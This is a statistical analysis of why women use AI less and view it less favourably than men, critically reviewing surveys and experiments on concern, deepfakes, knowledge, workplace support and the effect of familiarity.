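| Age group | Rank of concern for women | Rank of concern for men |
|---|---|---|
| 18–35 | 2nd | 5th |
| 36–50 | 1st | 1st |
| 51 and over | 1st | 2nd |

The difference between men and women is therefore clearest among young adults. But concern's rank also depends on how well the other variables predict use. If digital literacy and occupation predict young men's use especially well, concern will rank lower for young men than for young women, even if it predicts use equally well for both.

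The models do not predict use well. Their AUC ("area under the curve") was between 0.61 and 0.70, which means that if you pick one weekly user and one person who is not, both at random, the models will give the weekly user the higher score 61% to 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Concern accounted for 9% to 20% of the total importance score. This is a share of the model's predictive power, not of the differences between people, because importance scores add up to 100% however weak a model is. If a model explained 10% of the variation in use, a variable with a fifth of the importance would explain roughly 2%. The abstract of the paper's first version wrongly described the index as explaining "between 9 and 18 percent of the variation" in adoption.

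The importance scores also do not show whether concerned people use AI more or less. A variable scores high if it helps to identify users, whether they are more or less concerned than other people. The index combines concern about the environment, which is associated with more use, with concerns about jobs and privacy, which are associated with less. Its high rank for women therefore does not show that concerned women avoid AI.

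### Matching people across the two years

Because the survey questioned different people each year, Stephany and Duszynski matched each person surveyed in 2023 with people surveyed in 2024 who had the same sex, age, education and occupation. They then compared pairs in which the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society with pairs in which that person was not. They did the same for digital literacy. The table shows, for adults aged 18 to 35, the share of pairs in which the 2024 respondent used AI more often:

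| Compared with the 2023 match, the 2024 respondent was | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not more optimistic | 14% | 22% |
| More optimistic | 34% | 38% |
| Not more digitally literate | 18% | 19% |
| More digitally literate | 31% | 46% |

The rise in AI use associated with greater optimism was statistically significant among young women (from 14% to 34%) but not among young men (from 22% to 38%). The rise associated with greater digital literacy was significant only among young men. Stephany and Duszynski infer that optimism matters more for young women's use and literacy more for young men's.

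A significant result for one sex and an insignificant one for the other do not show that the sexes differ. The rises that went with optimism were 20 points for women and 16 for men. Suppose each had a margin of error of 18 points. The women's rise would be significant and the men's would not, but the 4-point difference between them would have a margin of about 25 points:

√(18² + 18²) ≈ 25

To support their claim, the researchers would need to test that difference directly.

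The matched pairs also do not show what happens when a person becomes more optimistic. Optimists use AI more than other people, so a 2024 optimist will often use it more than a less optimistic match from 2023, even if nobody has changed their mind. Using AI may make people more optimistic, rather than the other way round. DSIT also reports that the optimism question changed between the surveys and began to ask about AI's effect on people personally as well as on society.

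In the abstract of their first version, Stephany and Duszynski claimed that optimism "raises" young women's use and that differences in men's and women's perceptions were the "primary drivers" of the gap. The revised paper drops both terms and describes the results as associations, not effects.

Their figures do allow a rough estimate of how much optimism could matter. About 44% of men and 35% of women were optimistic about AI in 2024. Among women, 28.7% of optimists used AI weekly, compared with about 7.1% of the rest. If optimism caused the whole of that difference, and as many women as men were optimistic, women's rate of weekly use would rise by about 1.9 points:

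(0.44 − 0.35) × (28.7 − 7.1) ≈ 1.9

That is a third of the 5.7-point gap, and the true share is smaller if using AI also makes people optimistic. It is also unclear whether this is optimism about society, because the appendix gives identical figures, down to the number of respondents, for optimism about AI's effect on society and optimism about its effect on oneself. One set is probably a copying error.

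### Biased outputs

Women may distrust AI because it can treat them unfairly. Stephany and Duszynski cite research showing that online images exaggerate gender bias, and AI systems trained on such material can reproduce it. They add that if fewer women use AI, women's feedback will have less influence on how developers improve it.

It is less clear that bias lowers women's opinion of AI more than men's. Female AI experts worry about bias more than male experts do. But in the British survey of 2024, about 15% of men and 12% of women named it among the greatest risks. Respondents could choose only three risks, so some women may have considered bias serious but other risks worse.

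An experiment in the 2023 survey is more informative. The UK government's researchers showed people five pairs of imaginary uses of AI and asked which one in each pair they preferred. The uses varied in their task, benefit and risk. A risk of bias against certain groups made people slightly less likely to choose a use, and this effect was slightly stronger among women. The risk that someone could steal personal information had a larger effect, which was also stronger among women.

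The experiment shows that mentioning bias can change people's preferences, but the effect was small. What the AI would do accounted for 61% of the influence on people's choices, and all the risks together accounted for 24%. Most of the risks mattered less to the half of respondents who saw each risk together with a safeguard. This fits Stephany and Duszynski's view that making AI safer would reduce distrust.

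### Who appears in sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos made with AI that show real people naked or in sexual situations without their consent. Sexual deepfakes of public figures overwhelmingly show women. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites in July 2026 for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. He linked 138 women and nine men to sexual deepfakes, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After he adjusted for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences, women's odds of being linked to one were 33 times men's.

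Senior women, such as ministers and party leaders, were more likely to be affected than other women. Countries with laws specifically against deepfakes did not have lower rates. Shultz checked the method by searching for 100 invented names. Seven matched the names of real adult performers, so such coincidences could inflate the count of politicians unless he removed them all.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, later searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament, and four men to sexual deepfakes. They found actual fake images of only eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women. For another 22 members, they found pages that showed the member's biography or portrait beside a link to a "nudifier", an app that makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Many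 of the other cases were search results that remained after a site had closed or that led to no image.

The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reported a share in the US Congress similar to that in Europe. Shultz also cites a July 2026 study by the research group AI Forensics, which tested popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The study estimated that 95% of attempts to sexualise a picture targeted women.

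Surveys of the general public show a much smaller difference between women and men. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, found that 22.7% of men and 22.3% of women had experienced sexual abuse involving images. Women were 77% more likely than men to report it in South Korea, but men were 39% more likely than women to report it in Belgium. The survey covered all such abuse, including the sharing of real photographs, so it does not show who appears in deepfakes.

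Another study found that boys may be targets of deepfakes at least as often as girls. Renzella et al. (2026), in *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement*, asked school students about deepfakes before an AI workshop. About 12% of boys and 6% of girls said there had been a deepfake of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The question also covered non-sexual deepfakes, such as a joke video that puts a boy's face on a film character. Students could also report only the deepfakes they knew about.

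People who make and share deepfakes are more often male. In the same study, 23% of boys and 10% of girls had shared one. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,000 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes, and men were more likely than women to have done so.

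### Whether deepfakes make women distrust AI

Women are more afraid of deepfakes than men are. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, asked 1,403 British adults how fearful they were of becoming a target:

| Somewhat or very fearful of | Women | Men | Difference | Odds ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake pornography | 33% | 18% | 15 points | 2.2 |
| Deepfake scams | 67% | 54% | 13 points | 1.8 |
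| Other harmful deepfakes | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 1.5 |

In Sippy and colleagues' study, the share of women who feared deepfake pornography was about 82% higher than the share of men who did. They describe women as 127.4% more likely than men to fear it, but that figure compares odds.

Women were more fearful of all three kinds of deepfake, including scams, so their fear is not only about sexual abuse. Men were more likely to say they had come across most kinds, including pornographic ones, so women's greater fear does not seem to come from seeing more deepfakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that women may be more afraid because they know that most targets of deepfake pornography are women, but it also calls for more research on how deepfakes affect women psychologically.

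Abuse can also change what women do. A UN Women study of journalists, activists and other women in public life found that 41% had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% had held back from speaking out at work (reported in Davies, 2026, *'Virtual rape'*). But a woman could respond this way without thinking worse of AI if she blames the abusers or the social media companies.

Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* goes further and names fear for personal security as one of three reasons for the gap in opinion. The evidence for this is thin. Sippy and colleagues measured fear of deepfakes but not general opinions of AI, and the audits of politicians did not measure opinions. Researchers could test the explanation better by asking the same people about their fear of deepfakes and their opinions of AI, then checking whether the gender gap in opinion is smaller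 between men and women who are equally afraid. They could also show a randomly chosen group a news report about sexual deepfakes before asking all participants what they think of AI.

Even if fear of deepfake pornography strongly reduced optimism about AI, it would probably explain only part of the gender gap. If the fear made people 30 percentage points less likely to be optimistic, it would lower women's optimism by 4.5 points relative to men's, because women are 15 points more likely to have it (0.15 × 30). In Pew's 2026 survey of Americans, women were 11 to 12 points less optimistic than men.

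The timing does not suggest that deepfakes are the main cause either. Sippy and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of deepfake videos online rose by 550% between 2019 and 2023. Yet the gap in net sentiment between American men and women was 15 points in both 2021 and 2025. The spread of deepfakes did not widen the gap, though deepfakes may have replaced other reasons for women's concern or kept the gap from closing.

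## Explanation: knowledge, confidence and support

Women may also be warier of AI because they know less about it, feel less able to use it or get less help with it. Researchers usually give these reasons to explain why fewer women *use* AI. Seo and Chung attribute part of that gap to women's lower ratings of their own competence. According to eWeek, Otis and his co-authors list women's lower awareness of AI tools, weaker confidence in writing prompts and lower persistence after a disappointing answer. The same reasons could affect opinions, since people may distrust what they don't understand, but a woman can find ChatGPT hard to use without expecting AI to harm society.

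### How much people have heard about AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 55% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI, and 48% of men and 38% of women had heard a lot about chatbots. It also found that 22% of men and 15% of women were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots well.

The gap in confidence is about the size we would expect from the gap in daily use. If the confidence figures are shares of all adults, there were 81 very confident men for every 100 men who used chatbots daily (22 ÷ 27), and 75 very confident women for every 100 women who did. Confidence is both a cause and a result of practice, so we cannot tell from the survey which came first.

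Awareness cannot explain the whole gap in optimism. In the same survey, 29% of men and 17% of women expected AI to affect them positively. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the optimists had heard a lot about AI. Then 53% of the men who had heard a lot were optimistic (29 ÷ 55). If women who had heard a lot were equally optimistic, 22% of all women would be:

0.41 × 0.53 ≈ 0.22

That is still 5 points above the actual figure, so awareness would explain at most 7 of the 12 points. A more realistic estimate is much lower. If hearing a lot about AI made people 20 points more likely to be optimistic, the 14-point gap in awareness would explain about 3 points.

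People can also hear a lot about AI without understanding it, for example by reading about layoffs and deepfakes every day. Each respondent decides what counts as "a lot".

### The invented executives

Researchers at the Shorenstein Center tested how far people's claims to know about AI can be trusted by asking whether they knew of various AI executives. *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 98% of men said they knew of Elon Musk and 73% said they knew of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The researchers also asked about Susan Milner and Craig Dalton, whom they had made up, and 53% of men and 40% of women said they knew who these two were.

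Nobody can know of an executive who doesn't exist, so every such claim is false. Ordinary questions about knowledge measure both what people know and how readily they say they know it, while invented names measure only the second. Researchers can use the result to correct answers about real people. Suppose men who had never heard of Altman claimed to know of him as often as men claimed to know of the invented executives. Then only about 43% of men really knew of him:

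(0.73 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.43

If 43% of women also knew of him, and 40% of the other women claimed to, about 66% of women would say they knew of him. The survey would then show men 7 points ahead even though equal shares of men and women knew who he was.

This correction may go too far, because people who make false claims are not always bluffing. Milner and Dalton are ordinary surnames, so a respondent may have had someone else in mind. The survey also used an opt-in sample, and some people in such samples say yes to almost anything. That could explain why both figures are so high. The 13-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance, and these answers explain it only if more men than women give them.

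IBTimes UK reports that men and women differed far less in factual knowledge than in confidence and name recognition. According to Yildirim, men and women gave wrong answers at about the same rate, but women more often admitted that they did not know.

Unless the researchers counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, men must have given somewhat more correct answers than women, so these results don't quite mean that women knew as much as men. For example, if 20% of each sex answer a question wrongly, and 20% of men and 28% of women say they don't know, then 60% of men and 52% of women answer correctly.

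The check gives reason to doubt that Pew's 14-point gap in awareness reflects an equally large gap in knowledge. But it would be wrong to subtract 13 points from 14, because the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. A small difference in factual knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap in opinion, which exists even among AI experts.

Women may still be more hesitant because they *feel* less informed. That would help explain why more women than men are unsure how AI will affect them, but it would explain less well why more women expect harm. The Carnegie Endowment found that women in California answered "don't know" more often than men to nearly all its questions about AI, work and the economy.

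### Anxiety and perceived knowledge

*Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (Russo and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived knowledge, anxiety and attitudes in the same people. The online survey covered 335 adults, 175 of them women. Almost all were Italian, their average age was 30, and nearly half had no job. They answered 21 questions about anxiety, such as whether learning how an AI product works made them anxious, and 12 about positive attitudes. They also answered one question about how often they had used AI and one about how well informed they felt.

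| Measure | Scale | Men's average | Women's average | Difference in standard deviations | Variation linked to gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about AI | 1–7 | 3.52 | 4.00 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Positive attitudes | 1–5 | 3.40 | 2.97 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Use of AI | 1–7 | 4.37 | 3.21 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Perceived knowledge | 1–7 | 4.17 | 2.99 | 0.8 | 13% |

All four differences are too large to be due to chance. The widest is in perceived knowledge, but the study did not test what people knew, so some of that gap could come from men overstating their knowledge.

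Perceived knowledge did not predict attitudes once Russo and colleagues controlled for gender, age, anxiety and use of AI. Use did predict attitudes, which were 0.12 points more positive for each extra point of use. Women scored 1.16 points lower than men on use, which corresponds to 0.14 points, or about a third, of the 0.43-point gap in attitudes. Use explains that third only if using AI makes people like it, rather than the other way round.

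People who were more anxious about AI had less positive attitudes to it, and this link was stronger among men. According to the study's model, women's and men's attitudes were almost the same among people one standard deviation more anxious than average. Among people one standard deviation less anxious than average, women's attitudes were about 0.36 points less positive than men's, so reducing women's anxiety would not be enough to close the gap. Russo and colleagues suggest that women grow up seeing technology as a male domain, so their attitudes depend less on how anxious they feel.

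In the PNAS Nexus study, by contrast, men and women disagreed about AI mainly when they were risk-averse. Both results could be right, since disliking gambles is different from being nervous about AI. But the Italian result is uncertain. The estimated difference between men and women in the effect of anxiety was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26, so the true difference could be close to zero. The participants were also volunteers who were easy to reach. The study links anxiety to both use of AI and opinions about it, but cannot show that anxiety causes either.

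### Training and encouragement at work

The Shorenstein Center found that employed women were less likely than employed men to report receiving AI training, mentorship or encouragement to use AI at work. Men and women who had this support used AI more, felt more confident with it and saw more value in it.

McKinsey (2026) reports that even among entry-level employees in American companies, more men (33%) than women (21%) said their managers had encouraged them to use AI. It also found that 37% of entry-level women thought AI would improve their career prospects, compared with 60% of all employees. The second comparison does not isolate gender, because the figure for all employees includes senior staff.

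Support may not cause all of the extra AI use among workers who receive it. Employers are more likely to train people whose jobs suit AI, and managers may encourage those who already show an interest. Training also seems too weakly related to time savings to explain men's lead in them. Among workers who used AI at least monthly, Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of those with formal training from their employer saved an hour a week or more, compared with 67% of those without it. Even if the share with training were 20 points higher among male users than female users, the resulting gap in time savings would be only about 3 points among users. Because fewer than half of workers use AI that often, the gap among all workers would be about 1.5 points, while the actual gap is 11. Training could explain the rest only by leading more people to use AI in the first place.

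Workplace support therefore plausibly explains part of the gap in use, and perhaps part of the gap in how useful people find AI. It is a poor explanation for women's doubts about what AI will do to society, because teenage girls are also less optimistic than boys, and most of them have no employer to train or encourage them.

### Allowing or banning AI at a business school

Rules on AI may also affect women more than men. *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) surveyed 595 students at the Norwegian School of Economics between November 2023 and April 2024. In the survey, 75.7% of men and 60.7% of women used ChatGPT or similar tools at least occasionally, and 23.3% of men and 10.7% of women paid for a subscription. The students all followed the same programme and took mostly compulsory courses, so their choice of subject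 cannot explain the gap.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment. Some students read about a course that allowed AI and others about a course that banned it, and all said whether they would use it:

| Rule | Men who would use AI | Women who would use AI | Percentage-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 |
| AI banned | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 |

The ban lowered intended use by 37 points among women and by 21 points among men. It put off many men too, so Carvajal and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that men intended to use AI regardless of the rule. If half of each sex saw each rule, the 16.5-point difference between the two falls has a margin of error of about 14 points. Women probably did react more strongly, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The ban cut the odds of intending to use AI by a factor of 3.4 among men and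 5.7 among women, a difference that could be due to chance.

Women were also more likely to see using AI as cheating. Only 50% of women said that using it for course assignments was not cheating, compared with 64% of men, while 77% of women and 88% of men said the same about using it as a learning aid. When AI didn't give the answer they wanted, 71% of men and 55% of women kept trying.

The gap in use was no longer significant after Carvajal and colleagues controlled for all their measures of preferences, perceptions and exposure to AI. This does not show that those factors caused the gap. One factor was how much students enjoyed AI, for example, and enjoyment may increase with use.

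Lack of skill does not seem to have kept the strongest female students from using AI. Women with the highest admission grades used it about half as much as comparable men, while women with lower grades used it as much as men did. On a test of prompt writing, men did 34% better than women on average, but among students in the top fifth by grades, women succeeded 46% of the time and men 39%. Only 328 students gave a valid grade, so the top fifth contained about 66 people. That is too few to show that the women were better, but they clearly did not do much worse than the men, who used AI far more.

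The experiment explains the gap in use but not the gap in attitudes, because it measured what students intended to do under an imagined rule, not what they thought AI would do to them or to society. A woman who obeys a ban may still think AI is good. If more women than men are unsure whether using the tool is acceptable, the gap in use could also persist where access is equal, as it did in the Kenyan field studies.

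### How others judge women who use AI

Women may also have reason to avoid using AI at work if colleagues think less of them for it. Harvard Business Review's *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) found that using AI damaged women's reputation for competence about twice as much as men's, on average. Lean In's *The AI gender gap* misreports this as women being "twice as likely as men" to suffer such damage, but the average doesn't show how many people were affected.

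Low uptake of an AI coding assistant at a technology company led to the study. A year after the company gave the tool to its software engineers, only 41% of them, and only 31% of the women, had tried it. The main difference between men and women was in whether they tried it at all. Among those who did, women sent a median of 222 prompts and men 327 (Dataconomy, 2025), but individuals varied so much that gender barely predicted how many prompts an engineer would send (r = 0.03).

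The researchers suspected a "competence penalty". In a passage that Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* quotes, they argue that using technology for a task can suggest that the person could not do it alone. To test this, they asked 1,026 engineers, half of them women, to review a piece of Python code. All saw the same code, but the researchers varied whether they attributed it to a man or a woman and whether they said the author had used AI. The figures that Dataconomy gives imply these average ratings of the author's competence, on an 11-point scale:

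| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 (6%) |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 (13%) |

Reviewers rated the quality of identical code about the same whether or not they thought the author had used AI. They credited women who used AI with less of the work than men who used it (35% against 40%). Because the researchers varied only the description, the experiment shows that people judge engineers less competent for using AI.

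It is less certain that the penalty is greater for women. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, and about 256 reviewers rated each of the four descriptions. The margin of error on the difference between the men's and women's penalties is therefore about 0.5 points, slightly more than the observed difference of 0.42, so the penalty could be the same for both. Even then, women who used AI would get the lowest ratings, because reviewers rated women lower to begin with.

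Male reviewers who did not use AI seem to have been the harshest, but two accounts differ on the details. LeadDev reports that they rated women who used AI 26% less competent. According to Tech Monitor, they judged these women's code 26% more harshly than male reviewers who did use AI. The result is also less precise than the overall averages because it comes from only part of the sample.

Research on job applications gives mixed results. Pringle (2026) reports that when Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, used AI to write identical résumés, people criticized women more than men for using AI. But when Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate imaginary candidates, the managers rated women with top grades 7.6% higher if they had AI skills. AI skills did not raise the ratings of comparable men. Employers may welcome AI skills in general and still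 think less of someone who used AI for a particular piece of work.

A penalty can discourage women from using AI only if they expect one, and the coding experiment did not measure what women expected. More direct evidence comes from a survey at Fresno State, a university in California, in which 60.6% of female students and 49.7% of male students said they would be embarrassed if people found out that they used AI (cited in The Collegian, 2026). In a Lean In poll of 1,000 Americans, men were nearly 30% more likely than women to be praised for using AI at work. That difference could be small in absolute terms, and would be within the margin of error if, for example, 18% of men and 14% of women had been praised.

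Fear of being judged explains the gap in use more than the gap in attitudes, especially when colleagues can see the use. It could also make a woman expect AI to be bad for her own career, but it gives her little reason to think AI will harm society. If women are more embarrassed than men about using AI, more of them may deny it to pollsters, and surveys would then overstate the gap in use. This may be one reason women in the Shorenstein Center's survey were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, while browsing records showed no significant difference.

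## How use can even out while opinions do not

People deciding whether to use a chatbot mostly consider what it will do for them: whether it saves time, what it costs, and whether an employer or teacher expects it. Their opinion of AI also covers its effects on everyone else. A woman may think that AI will put many people out of work and still use ChatGPT to write a job application because it is faster. Refusing to use it would not save anyone's job, and could put her at a disadvantage if other applicants use it. Expecting AI to harm society therefore gives her only a weak reason to avoid using it.

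Doubts about the tool itself are a stronger reason not to use it. Pew Research Center found that among Americans who did not use chatbots in February 2026, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave concern about their personal information, and 45% gave distrust of the answers. Pew did not offer harm to society as a reason, so the survey does not show how many people avoid chatbots on principle.

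As AI gets cheaper and easier to use, people with doubts will try it for a smaller benefit. Popular chatbots have free versions, and search engines show AI summaries to people who never asked for them. Some people use AI without much liking it. A quarter of chatbot users told Pew that they enjoyed using chatbots "not too much" or "not at all".

### Users who do not expect AI to do good

Pew's totals show that many users are not optimistic about AI. In February 2026, 47% of women used chatbots and 11% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Even if every one of those optimists used a chatbot, another 36% of women must have used one without expecting AI to do good:

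47 − 11 = 36

That is about three-quarters of the women who use chatbots. For men, the minimum is 28% (50 − 22), or just over half of the men who use them. The table uses similar arithmetic for Pew's other questions.

| Chatbot users who | Women, at least | Men, at least | Share of female users | Share of male users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not expect a positive effect on society | 36% | 28% | 77% | 56% |
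| Do not expect a positive effect on themselves | 30% | 21% | 64% | 42% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 15% | 8% | 32% | 16% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are minimums, so the true figures are probably higher. People who "do not expect a positive effect" also include those who are unsure and those who expect good and bad effects in equal measure.

The totals don't determine what share of chatbot users expected AI to harm society, so the last row gives the possible range. Among women, 43% expected harm and 53% did not use chatbots. The women who expected harm could all be non-users, or they could all be users, in which case they would make up 91% of the women who use chatbots. For men, the share could be anything from 0% to 72%.

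Many people use AI despite having doubts about it. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society. These add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults were in both groups. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% had used AI while having little or no trust in it.

A survey that reports opinions by frequency of use gives an actual estimate instead of a minimum. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from an American research organisation, covers 1,090 adults questioned in November 2025:

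| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Expect AI to make society better | Expect AI to make society worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasionally | 26% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 19% | 65% |

About 30% of all adults used AI in their personal lives and expected it to make society worse:

0.21 × 31 + 0.16 × 47 + 0.26 × 63 ≈ 30

That is nearly half of all users. Occasional users were almost as pessimistic as people who never used AI.

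Women who are not optimistic about AI also account for part of the recent growth in use. In 2024, 28% of women had used a chatbot, so at most 28% could have used one without being optimistic about AI's effect on the country. By 2026, at least 36% of women used one without being optimistic about AI's effect on society. The share of women in this group therefore rose by at least 8 percentage points, unless Pew's changes to its questions distort the comparison.

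### Whether using AI makes people like it

Frequent users like AI more than other people do. In a 2025 survey described in Gallup's *AI*, 71% of daily users of generative AI thought it was the latest in a long line of technological advances, rather than something very different that threatened to harm people. Among people who never used it, 35% agreed. Gallup concluded that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow".

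According to *In-class AI usage and university students’ attitudes*, people who use AI may infer from their own behaviour that they approve of it, or adjust their opinions to match what they do. They may also become less anxious about AI as they get used to it.

But the link between use and approval does not show that use causes approval. People who already like AI may be more likely to try it. Something else, such as money or an interest in technology, may lead people both to use AI and to like it. For example, someone with a secure, well-paid office job has more tasks to give a chatbot and perhaps less to fear from it.

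Pew's results suggest that two groups can use AI at the same rate and still disagree about it. Among both upper-income adults and adults under 30, 66% used chatbots, but 33% of the upper-income group expected AI to harm society, compared with 48% of the young adults.

#### A British experiment

The best evidence that use changes opinion comes from an experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. All the participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the rest not to.

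Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, prior enthusiasm cannot explain these differences. But the researchers measured opinions straight after the tasks, so the effect may have faded within days.

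The ChatGPT group also placed themselves further to the left politically and were more supportive of government-provided training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that using AI made people expect to gain from it themselves, but also made them more concerned about those who would not.

The experiment gives no evidence that using AI brings men's and women's opinions closer together. The share who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 10 points among men and about 1 point among women. This difference was not statistically significant, and the sample contained fewer women than men, so the effect could be the same for both. Even then, the gap in opinion between men and women who use AI would stay the same.

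#### Following the same people over time

Opinions that people held before using AI can easily be mistaken for an effect of using it. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,899 people in Denmark, who answered questions about AI in healthcare in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and again in 2024. By then, 20% of them had used ChatGPT. In 2022, 62% of this group already thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of the others, so using ChatGPT cannot have caused that difference.

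Isaksen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that experience made unsure people more positive. Of those who answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of later ChatGPT users had come to see mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. Yet the share of *all* ChatGPT users who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points, exactly as much as among non-users:

| Saw mainly benefits | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
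|---|---|---|---|
| People who had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 61.5% | 55.7% | −5.8 |
| People who had not | 35.1% | 29.3% | −5.8 |

Both results can be correct because people's answers vary from one survey to the next. Someone who usually thinks AI is beneficial may say "don't know" one year and go back to their usual answer two years later. Since the ChatGPT users were more positive to begin with, more of those who were unsure would have moved to "benefits" even if ChatGPT had changed nobody's mind.

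Women in the study were less likely than men to become positive. Among people who had been unsure, women's odds of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure were 57% lower than men's, after adjusting for ChatGPT use, age, education and diabetes. However, the participants were 65 years old on average, nearly half had diabetes, and few used ChatGPT often. They also gave their views only on healthcare.

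Smaller studies suggest that experience can change what people worry about without making them more positive overall. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compares employees' views before and after an American state transport department tried Microsoft's Copilot. Afterwards, fewer employees worried about accuracy and privacy, but more worried about job skills and work practices. Using a chatbot lets people check how accurate it is, but not how it will affect employment.

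*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. They came to feel more dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. The sample is too small and specialised to represent the public, but the result shows that people can come to rely more on AI without becoming more enthusiastic about it.

Such panels can also lose many participants. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes an American panel that shrank from 1,007 people in its first survey to 434 in its sixth. If people who come to dislike AI are more likely to drop out, experience with AI will look more beneficial than it is.

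#### Opinions as AI spread

Public opinion has not generally improved as AI has become familiar. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023. They asked whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, such as whom to interview for a job. The share of answers calling this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, although 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT by the second survey.

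Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions and men's for only one. The gap between women and men widened for medical diagnosis and for stopping a patient's therapy. However, averaged over all seven decisions, gender did not significantly predict acceptance in either year.

More recent American polls show the same pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Yet the share who thought it did more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which is about the 2023 level. Familiarity may still have made individual users more positive while something else, such as fear for jobs, made the public as a whole more negative.

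### What women's faster uptake should have done

Men and women seem to disagree about AI even when both use it, which suggests that familiarity does not decide their opinions. Pew and NORC have not published users' opinions separately for men and women, but the British experiment allows a rough comparison. Everyone in it had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it. Among those told not to use ChatGPT for the tasks, women were significantly less likely than men to expect to benefit from AI and more likely to want the government to limit it. Nearly all the AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024 had used chatbots, and the gap between men's and women's opinions was even wider among them than among the public.

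Men's more frequent use of AI also explains little of the gap in opinions. NORC's table shows opinions by how often people use AI. If those figures applied equally to men and women, then at the rates of daily, less frequent and no use that Pew found in 2026, 54% of men and 56% of women would expect AI to make society worse. NORC found 49% and 59%, so differences in use would account for about 2 of the 10 points.

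In NORC's surveys, women's personal use of AI also rose from 43% to 58% between April and November 2025, and men's from 55% to 67%. NORC first asked about AI's effect on society in August, when 51% of women and 52% of men expected AI to make society worse. By November the share had risen to 59% among women and fallen to 49% among men, though the fall could easily be chance. The rise among women is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with AI improved opinions of it. But the evidence is weak, because the margin of error on the change among women is at least 6 points and most of the growth in their use came before August.

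Pew's surveys cover a longer period. Between 2024 and 2026, women's use of chatbots rose by 19 points and men's by 11. In NORC's data, 47% of users and 19% of people who never used AI expected it to make society better. If use caused that whole 28-point difference, women's optimism should have risen by about 5 points and men's by about 3:

0.19 × 28 ≈ 5.3

0.11 × 28 ≈ 3.1

The share of women who expected a positive effect was 12% in 2024 and 11% in 2026, while the share of men was 22% in both years. The question's wording changed slightly, but this is unlikely to have hidden a 5-point rise among women. Either use affects opinion much less than the comparison of users with non-users suggests, or something else offset its effect.

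The gap between men and women is a weaker test, because even a strong effect of familiarity would have narrowed it by only about 2 points. That is less than the margin of error of about 3 points on the change in the gap. The British experiment implies a still smaller change. If using ChatGPT permanently made people 8 points more optimistic, women's faster uptake would have narrowed the gap by only 0.6 points:

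(0.19 − 0.11) × 8 ≈ 0.6
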